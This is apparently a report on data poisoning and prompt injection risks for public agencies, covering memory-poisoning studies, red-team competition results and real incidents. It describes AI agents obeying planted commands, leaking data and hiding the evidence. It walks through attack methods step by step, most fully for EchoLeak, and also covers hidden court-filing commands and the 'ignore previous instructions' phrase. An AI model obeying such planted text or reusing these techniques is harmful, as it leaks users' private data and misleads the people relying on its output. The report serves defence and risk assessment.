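A planted document can also contain a command, which makes it a prompt injection. Safeguards that separate instructions from data do little against false content, because even a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would still repeat a planted falsehood.

Zou and colleagues compared planted commands with planted false statements on the Natural Questions dataset. Texts that ordered the model to give the false answer succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 97% for false statements. They attribute the difference partly to earlier prompt injections not being written to rank highly in a search. They add that commands are easier to detect.

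### Poisoning an agent's memory

An assistant's short-term memory lasts only for the current session. Many assistants also have a long-term memory, a store of notes about the user or past tasks that the system searches in later sessions. It works much like a document store, except that the assistant or a companion program writes the notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) warns that agents retrieve these notes without verifying where they came from.

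An attack on long-term memory often begins with a prompt injection that plants a falsehood in the agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing the false statement that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the false preference may forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its prompt.

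*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step of such an attack on six models. The attacks used documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to plant false notes. Some notes were about the user's preferences or beliefs, and others told an agent how to act. The table shows the range of results across the models when the assistant controls its own memory and the later request is related to the note.

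| Step | Preferences and beliefs | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the false note | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| A later session retrieves it | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| The note, once retrieved, changes the behaviour | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| The whole attack succeeds | 41–74% | 3–66% |

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the 60–89% in the third row is a conditional rate, not the success rate of the whole attack. For unrelated requests, the whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. The choice of model also mattered, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of the notes about agent actions, while GPT-5.4 stored 97%.

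To study how long the effect lasts, Yang and colleagues placed one poisoned text in the first session and then ran ordinary tasks on five memory systems. When all the tasks were of the same kind, such as banking, the agent followed the attacker's instruction in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Tuning the text to the memory system raised the highest rate to 46%.

In longer runs of up to 60 sessions with mixed tasks, the effect faded in four systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta permanently keeps a core set of notes in the prompt.

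Poison can also spread within an agent's memory. When the agent acts on a false note, the system may save a record of that action, which becomes a second poisoned entry. Deleting the original note may therefore leave the memory poisoned.

These tests began with an empty memory, which helps the attacker because the planted text doesn't have to compete with genuine notes for retrieval. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 sessions of harmless history, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% (Letta) and 5.3%. In the worst system, 45% of runs still had at least one later task in which the system followed the attacker's instruction.

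Some companies already use memory poisoning for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that carry a hidden instruction to the visitor's assistant, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count includes all attempts, whether or not they worked.

### The Pravda network and content on the open web

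An assistant that searches the web in effect uses the whole web as its document store, and anyone can add to it. The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza (2025) reports that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

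Few people seem to read the network's articles. One site that The Decoder checked had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably aimed at AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The articles could influence a chatbot through its training data or live web search.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

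*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a peer-reviewed audit, disputes that figure. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Its own test put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 8% of answers, most of which did not support the claim.

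Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The audit attributes them to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources are scarce, and finds little evidence of deliberate grooming. This argument is stronger against the claim that the network has changed the models through training than against the claim that it influences them through search. A planted page in a data void can easily be retrieved because it has little competition.

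Later audits fit this explanation. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they were data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that the models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers.

Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

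*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a larger study, which found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. Rates were lower still for general questions about Ukraine, and when the models did give the Kremlin's view, their answers cast doubt on it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions and models.

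The dispute is therefore largely about which questions to ask. Greene and Shapiro give the better estimate of what an ordinary user will see, while the GDI figure is for a deliberately unfavourable case. A public agency may be closer to the unfavourable case than its staff expect, because people ask it about local schemes, minor regulations and individual offices that few reliable websites cover. Unless the agency restricts its assistant to approved sources, a handful of planted pages could make up most of the search results on such a subject.

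## How prompt injection makes a system follow an attacker's text

A planted falsehood affects answers about its own subject, but a planted command can affect anything the system is able to do.

Rehberger credits the discovery of prompt injection to Preamble, a company that reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, four months before Willison named it. Greshake and colleagues published the first paper on indirect prompt injection in 2023.

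### One sequence of tokens

When a caseworker asks an assistant to summarise an email, the model receives the operator's instructions, the request and the email as one sequence of tokens. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, notes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data in this way.

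The software usually adds markers to show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are only more tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails, so nothing prevents a sentence in the email from influencing the output as strongly as one from the operator. Attackers exploit this by imitating the markers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that fake markers were among the most successful techniques against models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

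### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Many security staff first compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to a database. A badly written website might paste whatever a visitor types as a surname straight into an SQL command. The visitor can then type a quotation mark to end the surname early, followed by SQL that adds a second command, which the database runs. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* (2025), such attacks led to data breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government in the 2010s.

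Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats anything in the placeholder as a name to look up. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better methods.

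A prompt does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. In David C's example of a CV with a hidden command, the developer can label the CV as data, but the model must still read it to score it. "Ten years' experience" should raise the score, but "approve this candidate" should not. A database doesn't have to make this distinction when it handles a surname, but a language model does, and it relies on the same next-token prediction that the attacker is trying to influence.

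David C considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a complete fix, and recommends treating the model as a confused deputy instead. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, draws a similar comparison with Unix programs that run with their owner's high privileges no matter who starts them. Engineers can fix a conventional program of this kind by making it check who is asking before it acts. That check is difficult with a language model because a tool call looks the same whether the operator's words or a stranger's words produced it, which is why David C calls the model "inherently confusable".

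### Whether the flaw is permanent

David C's post is not entirely consistent about whether prompt injection can be mitigated. It says that "current" models enforce no boundary and that there is "a good chance" it will never be properly mitigated, but it also says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated.

The argument supports only the more cautious version because it is based on how today's models work. It does not rule out a future model that tracks where each token came from and enforces the difference. It also covers only the model. Ordinary software around the model can block an action regardless of the model's output, so a system can be safer than the model inside it.

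Even perfect labels might not solve the problem, because in much office work outside text is supposed to influence what the system does. When a claimant emails to ask for a form to be sent to a new address, the email is both data and a request. The assistant can know that a stranger wrote it and still not know whether to act on it. An attacker can also distort how the system carries out the user's task without replacing the task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) was designed to test this kind of attack.

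Suppliers do not promise a cure either. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Google would gain commercially from announcing a fix, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. An agency buying a system today should expect the flaw to last for the life of the contract, though it may not be permanent.

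### From planted text to harm: the EchoLeak case

An indirect injection must pass through several steps to do harm. The attacker must first deliver the text. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that site owners and ordinary contributors, as well as outside attackers, can embed instructions in web pages. The system must then retrieve the text, the model must follow it, and the system's resulting action must have the effect the attacker wants.

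EchoLeak is the best-documented example. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ravia's report and the case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. **Delivery.** The attacker sends an employee an email. Microsoft had a filter for injected prompts, but the email passed because it read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI.
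2. **Retrieval.** The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search puts part of the email into the prompt. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email with many sections on subjects staff often ask about, such as leave, and repeating the instructions in each one. A search that splits documents into chunks would then have many chances to match the email to a question.
3. **Obedience.** The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into a web address belonging to the attacker. The email also asks the reader never to refer to it, so the answer does not cite it.
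4. **Tool call.** Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack used the display of the answer as its tool. The web address was presented as an image, and browsers load images automatically. Copilot normally removed outside links but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, so the attackers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service that fetches outside pages.
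5. **Effect.** The request arrives at the attacker's server with the stolen information in the address. The employee sees nothing worse than a broken image.

The attack could leak anything in the model's prompt, including the chat history and any emails or files Copilot had fetched for the employee. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. "Zero-click" means the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the attacker's email.

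Rehberger had already listed 11 products that could leak data through images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. EchoLeak used the same basic method, but it also got past several safeguards, each considered good practice, in a widely used office product.

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it and that customers needed to do nothing. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These changes block the route through which data could have leaked and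 reduce what reaches the model, but they do not give the model a boundary between instructions and data.

Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting or user behaviour would have prevented the attack in the months before the fix. Aim also claims that other vendors' products would not have helped, but it sells protective software for AI systems, so this claim deserves some caution. However, Microsoft's own advisory rated the flaw critical, which supports Aim's main findings.

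### Why tools and private data raise the stakes

Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. A system with all three can leak data. An assistant connected to a mailbox already has the first two, because a mailbox holds private messages and accepts email from strangers. The third can be as simple as displaying an image, as in EchoLeak.

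The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent that can change things may do harm without sending any data out. Rehberger describes a web page that caused a ChatGPT plugin to make private code repositories public. Another page made an agent built on Anthropic's Claude download and run malware, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

Permissions that look safe one at a time can also be dangerous together. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that can list files, encrypt them and delete the originals. Each action is routine administration, but in sequence they amount to a ransomware attack.

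### What the tests have measured

CAISI's January 2025 tests showed that a measured success rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across a planted instruction while doing a legitimate task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated office, and tested them on other tasks in the same office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel service and messaging system, although they had not been designed for those settings.

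CAISI also tried five harmful goals 25 times each, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%. The gap suggests that repeated attempts kept failing for some combinations of task and goal but succeeded easily for others. An average can therefore hide the cases that matter most to an agency, such as downloading and running a malicious script, which had both a high success rate and severe consequences in CAISI's tests.

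Those numbers are now out of date because developers have since trained their models to resist such attacks. Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. An attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

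These rates look much lower than CAISI's, but they count every attempt, including early experiments that an attacker would discard. At least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts. If these had been spread evenly across the scenarios, each with the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 80% of scenarios instead of 35%. As in CAISI's tests, the weakness seems to be concentrated in certain tasks.

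Attackers in the competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages an outsider usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Attackers can also reuse successful attacks against other models. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44–81% of the time, while those that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not always more robust, so an agency can't assume that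 the most capable product is the safest.

Organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By that autumn, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against some recent Gemini and Claude models. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and refined their attacks over up to 320 attempts per scenario.

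Each of the 100 scenarios gave the target model a task and a tool unrelated to that task. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model record blood pressure readings in a health app. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded.

| Target model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
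| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. None of the three Flash models beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts when used as attackers. A model that passes this year's tests may therefore fail against stronger attackers next year, even if the model is unchanged.

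The figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google places around its Gemini models. They also chose mostly harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse than obviously malicious ones. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with Google's surrounding defences on, a different attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to the defences.

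Few attackers could make 320 attempts on an agency's live system without someone noticing, but they may not need to, because anyone can buy access to the same commercial model and practise on it.

Two other tests are closer to everyday office use. *INFUSE* (2026) ran attacks on agents from several model families. Another language model judged that the agent was compromised in an average of 19.6% of runs, while a simpler rule-based check gave a figure of 15.4%. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in documents that a model used to produce compliance paperwork, a task much like scoring a CV. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o and 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Agencies sometimes run small open models on their own servers to keep data in-house, but these results suggest that doing so may increase the risk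 of injection.

Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every direct attempt to override its instructions, so the successful attacks behind its 10.7% average were of other kinds. A buyer who tests a product only with "ignore previous instructions" would learn very little about its vulnerability to prompt injection.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is less evidence of prompt injection from real attacks than from tests. The clearest case so far involves Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Its developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan published details of a vulnerability in this set-up on 9 February 2026. Eight days later, an unknown person exploited it to release an unauthorised version of Cline. For eight hours,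 every developer who updated the tool also received OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for.

An attacker used a public form to submit a problem report whose title made the sorting agent run the attacker's commands. Weaknesses in the automated build system then exposed the credentials for publishing new versions, which the attacker used to put extra software on other people's computers. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft of those credentials to 27 January, before Khan's disclosure. It also notes that the added software was not malicious and that the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration.

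Commands can also come from a supplier the agency trusts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Chinese cloud provider's official command-line tool returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. The messages asked the agent to send back the user's login name, the computer's internet address, the agent's own operating instructions and a list of its tools. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. There is no sign that any agent complied, and one other user could not reproduce the messages. The developer who reported them confirmed that they came over a genuine, certified connection to the provider, so checking their source would not have been enough to make them safe to follow.

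Most planted instructions on the open web still seem crude. Google searched a large public archive of web pages for them in 2026 and got an overwhelming number of false alarms, many from articles explaining prompt injection. Most of the real instructions were pranks, experiments or attempts to influence search results, according to a summary by daily.dev, although malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a passage saying that a small number tried to steal data and that Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. The search covered ordinary web pages, so it would not have found instructions sent by private email, as in EchoLeak.

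## Why public agencies are exposed and what has happened so far

Data poisoning and prompt injection both depend on getting text into a system, and the law often guarantees outsiders that access at public agencies. An agency usually has to accept claims, complaints, consultation replies and tenders from anyone entitled to send them, including people with a reason to deceive it, whereas a company can turn away a customer or close its contact form.

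### Features of government that raise the risk

The duty to accept outside text mainly raises the risk of indirect prompt injection. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), from an advisory centre in the state courts of Minas Gerais, Brazil, gives examples of commands a party could hide in a court filing. One tells an AI tool that summarises the case to leave out the other side's arguments and mark the case as extremely urgent. If a judge relied on that summary, the opponent could lose without a proper hearing, and other people's cases would wait longer.

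Agencies also hold data that people have to provide. People cannot lawfully hide their income from the tax office, and few patients can keep their medical history from a public hospital. If an AI assistant can search these records, an attacker could use prompt injection to steal valuable data. A leak from a benefits system could reveal someone's current address to a violent former partner.

A wrong answer from an agency can have legal consequences. If an attacker poisons an assistant's document store with a false appeal deadline, a claimant who relies on that date may lose the right to appeal. A poisoned fraud model could stop payments to honest people, and each decision would stand until somebody challenged it.

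Many agencies depend on the same few suppliers, so one weakness can affect all of them. Brazil's courts use an AI tool called Galileu nationwide, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. An injection that worked on Galileu in one court would probably work in others, harming the opposing party in each case. A poisoned model would likewise affect every agency that used it. Sharing a supplier also makes repairs quicker, as when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak centrally.

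Old systems make data poisoning easier, because an intruder who gets into a poorly protected case database can alter records that the agency later uses to train a model. The harm might appear only months later, when the retrained model starts to reject valid claims. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former officials and security experts that old systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could open paths into US government networks. They were concerned about AI agents breaking in, but human intruders could use the same paths.

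Governments also attract attackers who work for other states. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), describes them as typically well funded and skilled. They have the resources to poison data that a supplier may not use until it trains its next model. They could also plant web pages about a little-known voting rule, and a public assistant might repeat their content to voters. Former US military officials quoted by Marine Corps Times are more worried about prompt injection, and expect attackers to use commands that make chatbots copy files or spread lies.

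Banks and private hospitals share some of these features, but they rarely have all of them at once.

### How widely governments use AI

US state governments have adopted generative AI quickly. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that 82% of 51 state and territorial chief information officers said in 2025 that employees used it in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The figures count governments where some staff use these tools, so the share of staff who use them could be much lower. Common tasks include summarising documents and responding to emails, both of which can bring outside text into a prompt.

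The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit that advises state and local governments, concludes in *Prompt Injections* (2026) that prompt injection is probably a growing threat to these governments, partly because so many have adopted generative AI. Citing public reporting, it says attackers are already testing the technique as a way to steal information and get into networks.

Ireland is at an earlier stage. In NCSC-IE's survey, seven of twelve organisations gave at least some staff access to a cloud-based language model, and only one gave it to everybody.

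### Ireland's assessment of its public sector

NCSC-IE began its assessment by reviewing standards, official guidance and reports on current threats. It then checked the assessment's design with GovCORE, a group representing public bodies, surveyed the group's members and interviewed staff at selected organisations.

Only 12 of the 77 people invited to take the survey replied (16%), from eight government departments and four agencies. One person's answer changes a result by eight percentage points, so the survey gives a rough picture of these twelve organisations and a very uncertain one of Irish government as a whole.

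Three-quarters of the respondents had policies and some basic security controls for AI. Almost 60% planned to pilot new AI tools within a year and half planned to expand existing ones, but only a quarter planned new security controls. NCSC-IE also found that few organisations had monitoring designed for AI. Seven respondents named data quality as a challenge. This matters for poisoning because an organisation that struggles with ordinary errors will find it hard to notice malicious ones.

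The respondents were more worried about their own staff and suppliers than about attacks on models. Seven were very concerned about "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without approval), and six about risks from AI suppliers. Two were very concerned about model poisoning, which NCSC-IE defines as direct changes to a model. At most one was very concerned about prompt injection or jailbreaking. The survey did not ask separately about data poisoning. Low concern about prompt injection may be reasonable while an organisation has no agents, but half of these organisations planned to expand their use of AI.

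The assessment lists six kinds of asset at risk and the main threats to each. The last column of this table shows which of the two attacks the assessment lists for each kind.

| Asset | Examples | Attack named |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Personal data, classified information, training data | Data poisoning |
| Identity and access management | User permissions, service accounts, access keys | Prompt injection |
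| IT infrastructure, including AI models | Networks, servers, databases, models | Neither |
| AI agents | Automation platforms, connections to other systems, credentials | Both |
| Operational processes | Service delivery, incident response | Data poisoning |
| Suppliers | Cloud services, third-party software | Neither |

An agency that copies this list should add prompt injection as a threat to data, because NCSC-IE's own case studies include EchoLeak, which put data at risk. The list does include supply chain attacks, which could bring a poisoned model into an agency.

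NCSC-IE also wrote five hypothetical scenarios, one for each stage in the life of an AI system. In one, a public body uses AI agents to sort tax filings, apply rules and take follow-up actions. A criminal exploits a vulnerability in the platform that runs the agents, then makes them skip fraud checks and issue false refunds on a large scale. The agents also misclassify honest people's filings, and the criminal steals taxpayers' data through the agents' connections to other systems.

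In the health scenario, state-sponsored attackers get into the systems where a public body is developing a diagnostic tool. They plant scripts in the model that leak patient records. The model also produces wrong diagnoses and treatment recommendations.

The tax criminal breaks into software and the health attackers alter the model directly, so neither scenario is strictly prompt injection or data poisoning. But attackers with much less access could cause similar harm. A command hidden in the free text of a tax return might cause an AI agent to approve a refund, and a diagnostic model trained on false patient records could learn the wrong pattern.

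In the scenario closest to data poisoning, a disgruntled employee changes the historical usage data behind an AI tool's forecasts for an electricity grid, which leads to power shortages in some areas and overloads in others. The employee already has legitimate access to the data, so keeping outsiders out would not prevent the attack.

### Hidden commands in court filings

Confirmed attacks on government AI systems are few. The best-documented ones are prompt injections in court filings, most of them in Brazil.

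In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, penalised two lawyers for white text on a white background in a claim against an employer. According to the ruling as translated by JetStream Security, the judge was reviewing the claim with a tool called Galileu, which identified the invisible text. The text instructed any AI system to respond to the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command the system received. The Mato Grosso bar association (OAB-MT) puts the value of the claim at R$842,500.87. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, reports a joint penalty of 10% of that value, or about R$84,000.

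It is unclear whether the lawyers were trying to manipulate the court. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, gives Galileu as the target. Elias, Matias Advogados say the command asked for a superficial defence, which the employer's lawyers would write. OAB-MT reports that the employer defaulted, so if its lawyers were the target, the command achieved nothing. The court upheld part of the claim. ot.gr's *Brazil courts confront AI prompt injection attempts by lawyers* (2026) reports that staff caught the attempt before it could affect the proceedings.

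Other cases soon followed:

- **Minas Gerais:** OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026) describes hidden commands aimed at AI systems in the state's courts, which led to sanctions and to ethical and criminal investigations.
- **Rondônia:** the state bar association suspended a lawyer while it investigated hidden commands in a petition, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026). The judge had found that the commands could influence any AI system the court might use to read the petition, which does not establish that one had read it.
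- **Bahia:** Galileu detected a hidden command in a labour court document, and the court fined the lawyer responsible, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

In a similar US case, a judge noticed unusual white space in two of a plaintiff's filings, according to an order quoted by 404 Media. The space contained nearly invisible instructions for any AI system reviewing the filing to produce only output favourable to the plaintiff. The law firm Holland & Hart reports that the judge, Walter M. Spader Jr., compared this to a private communication with the court, because the other side could neither see nor answer the instructions. The judge welcomed the use of AI to prepare filings and objected only to the concealment.

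These attempts are confirmed, but none of the accounts shows that a hidden command changed a decision. The attempts do show that people with something to gain will try prompt injection on a public body, even lawyers, who sign their filings and can lose the right to practise. Someone who replies anonymously to a public consultation risks much less.

Brazilian courts now treat prompt injection as a practical problem. In June, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the country's courts, wrote in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) that the risk was no longer merely hypothetical. In July, the state court of Acre adopted the Minas Gerais advice and a security protocol from another court, as Cardozo and Silva (2026) set out in *Nota Técnica 24/2026*.

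The evidence on data poisoning is weaker. NCSC-IE drew its case studies from attacks around the world, but its only example of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot run by Microsoft, not a public agency, and Tay's failure may have had other causes.

### Vulnerable products and attacks carried out with AI

Agencies can also inherit weaknesses from commercial products. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) describes flaws in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, two platforms for building agents. Attackers could use public web forms to make an agent leak data. Both companies have issued fixes. The entry, also AI-generated, classes the flaws as exploited in practice, but it is not evidence of an attack on a public agency. The method matters to government because many agencies take claims and complaints through web forms and may want an agent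 to process them.

Attacks that use AI against government computers differ from attacks on the government's own AI systems. In November 2026, a cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which took its online services down as a precaution but kept paying benefits and pensions. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not explain whether AI had helped human attackers or carried out the attack itself. In either case, AI was the attacker's tool, and Burnham said nothing to indicate that anyone had poisoned the department's own AI systems or injected commands into them.

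*AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another such case, in which AI agents trying to get public data appear to have attempted to hack websites of the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. The apparent attacks used SQL injection, which is different from prompt injection despite the similar name. An agency should record incidents like these in its risk register, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks government AI.

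### Why there are so few confirmed cases

Attacks may be rare. Most government AI still summarises, searches or drafts, so a successful injection often gains the attacker little. Older methods also still work, and an attacker who can get in through an unpatched server doesn't need to manipulate a chatbot. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but that these did not exploit new kinds of weakness. However, Microsoft wrote in its annual security report, as quoted by Marine Corps Times, that adversaries are increasingly using methods such as prompt injection against AI systems.

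Poor detection is probably a larger part of the explanation. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça warns that a summary can look impartial even after a hidden command has distorted it. It adds that human review may become a formality in busy courts unless reviewers can trace a summary to its sources. Few of the Irish organisations had monitoring designed for AI, so most would be unlikely to notice such an attack.

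The Brazilian cases also fit this explanation, since both labour courts had a tool that detected the hidden text. White text is one of the easiest disguises to find because changing the font colour reveals it. CIJMG lists other disguises, including zero-width characters, image captions and words spelled out by the first letters of successive paragraphs. Courts are therefore likely to catch the clumsiest attackers first, and a country with no known cases may just lack a way to find them.

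Poisoning should be even harder to detect, because a wrong decision in one person's case looks much like an ordinary mistake. The agency might need to compare many decisions to see a pattern, then trace it to training data it may no longer have.

Secrecy may hide some cases too. Brazilian court rulings are often public, whereas a tax office or defence ministry has reasons not to publicise a successful attack. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even minimal federal standards for disclosing their use of AI. If an agency does not fully disclose which systems it uses, the public is unlikely to hear about attacks on them. This makes secrecy plausible, but it does not show that any incidents have been hidden.

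The existing evidence cannot show how much each explanation contributes to the small number of confirmed cases. Poor detection has the most direct support, and it would keep that number low even if attacks were common and every agency reported what it found. The small number of cases is therefore not proof that an attack on an agency's own systems is unlikely.

### Gaps in official lists of AI systems

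An agency cannot look for attacks on a system it doesn't know it has. Information about which models UK departments use comes out piecemeal. In November 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions whether it used any China-based developer's open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters are published for others to download and run. The department replied that it did not, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

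The answer covers only that department, and it may miss open-weight models that suppliers have built into larger products without the department knowing. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, ministers would need to know quickly which services depended on it. Without a complete central list, officials would have to ask every department, and each department would have to ask its suppliers.

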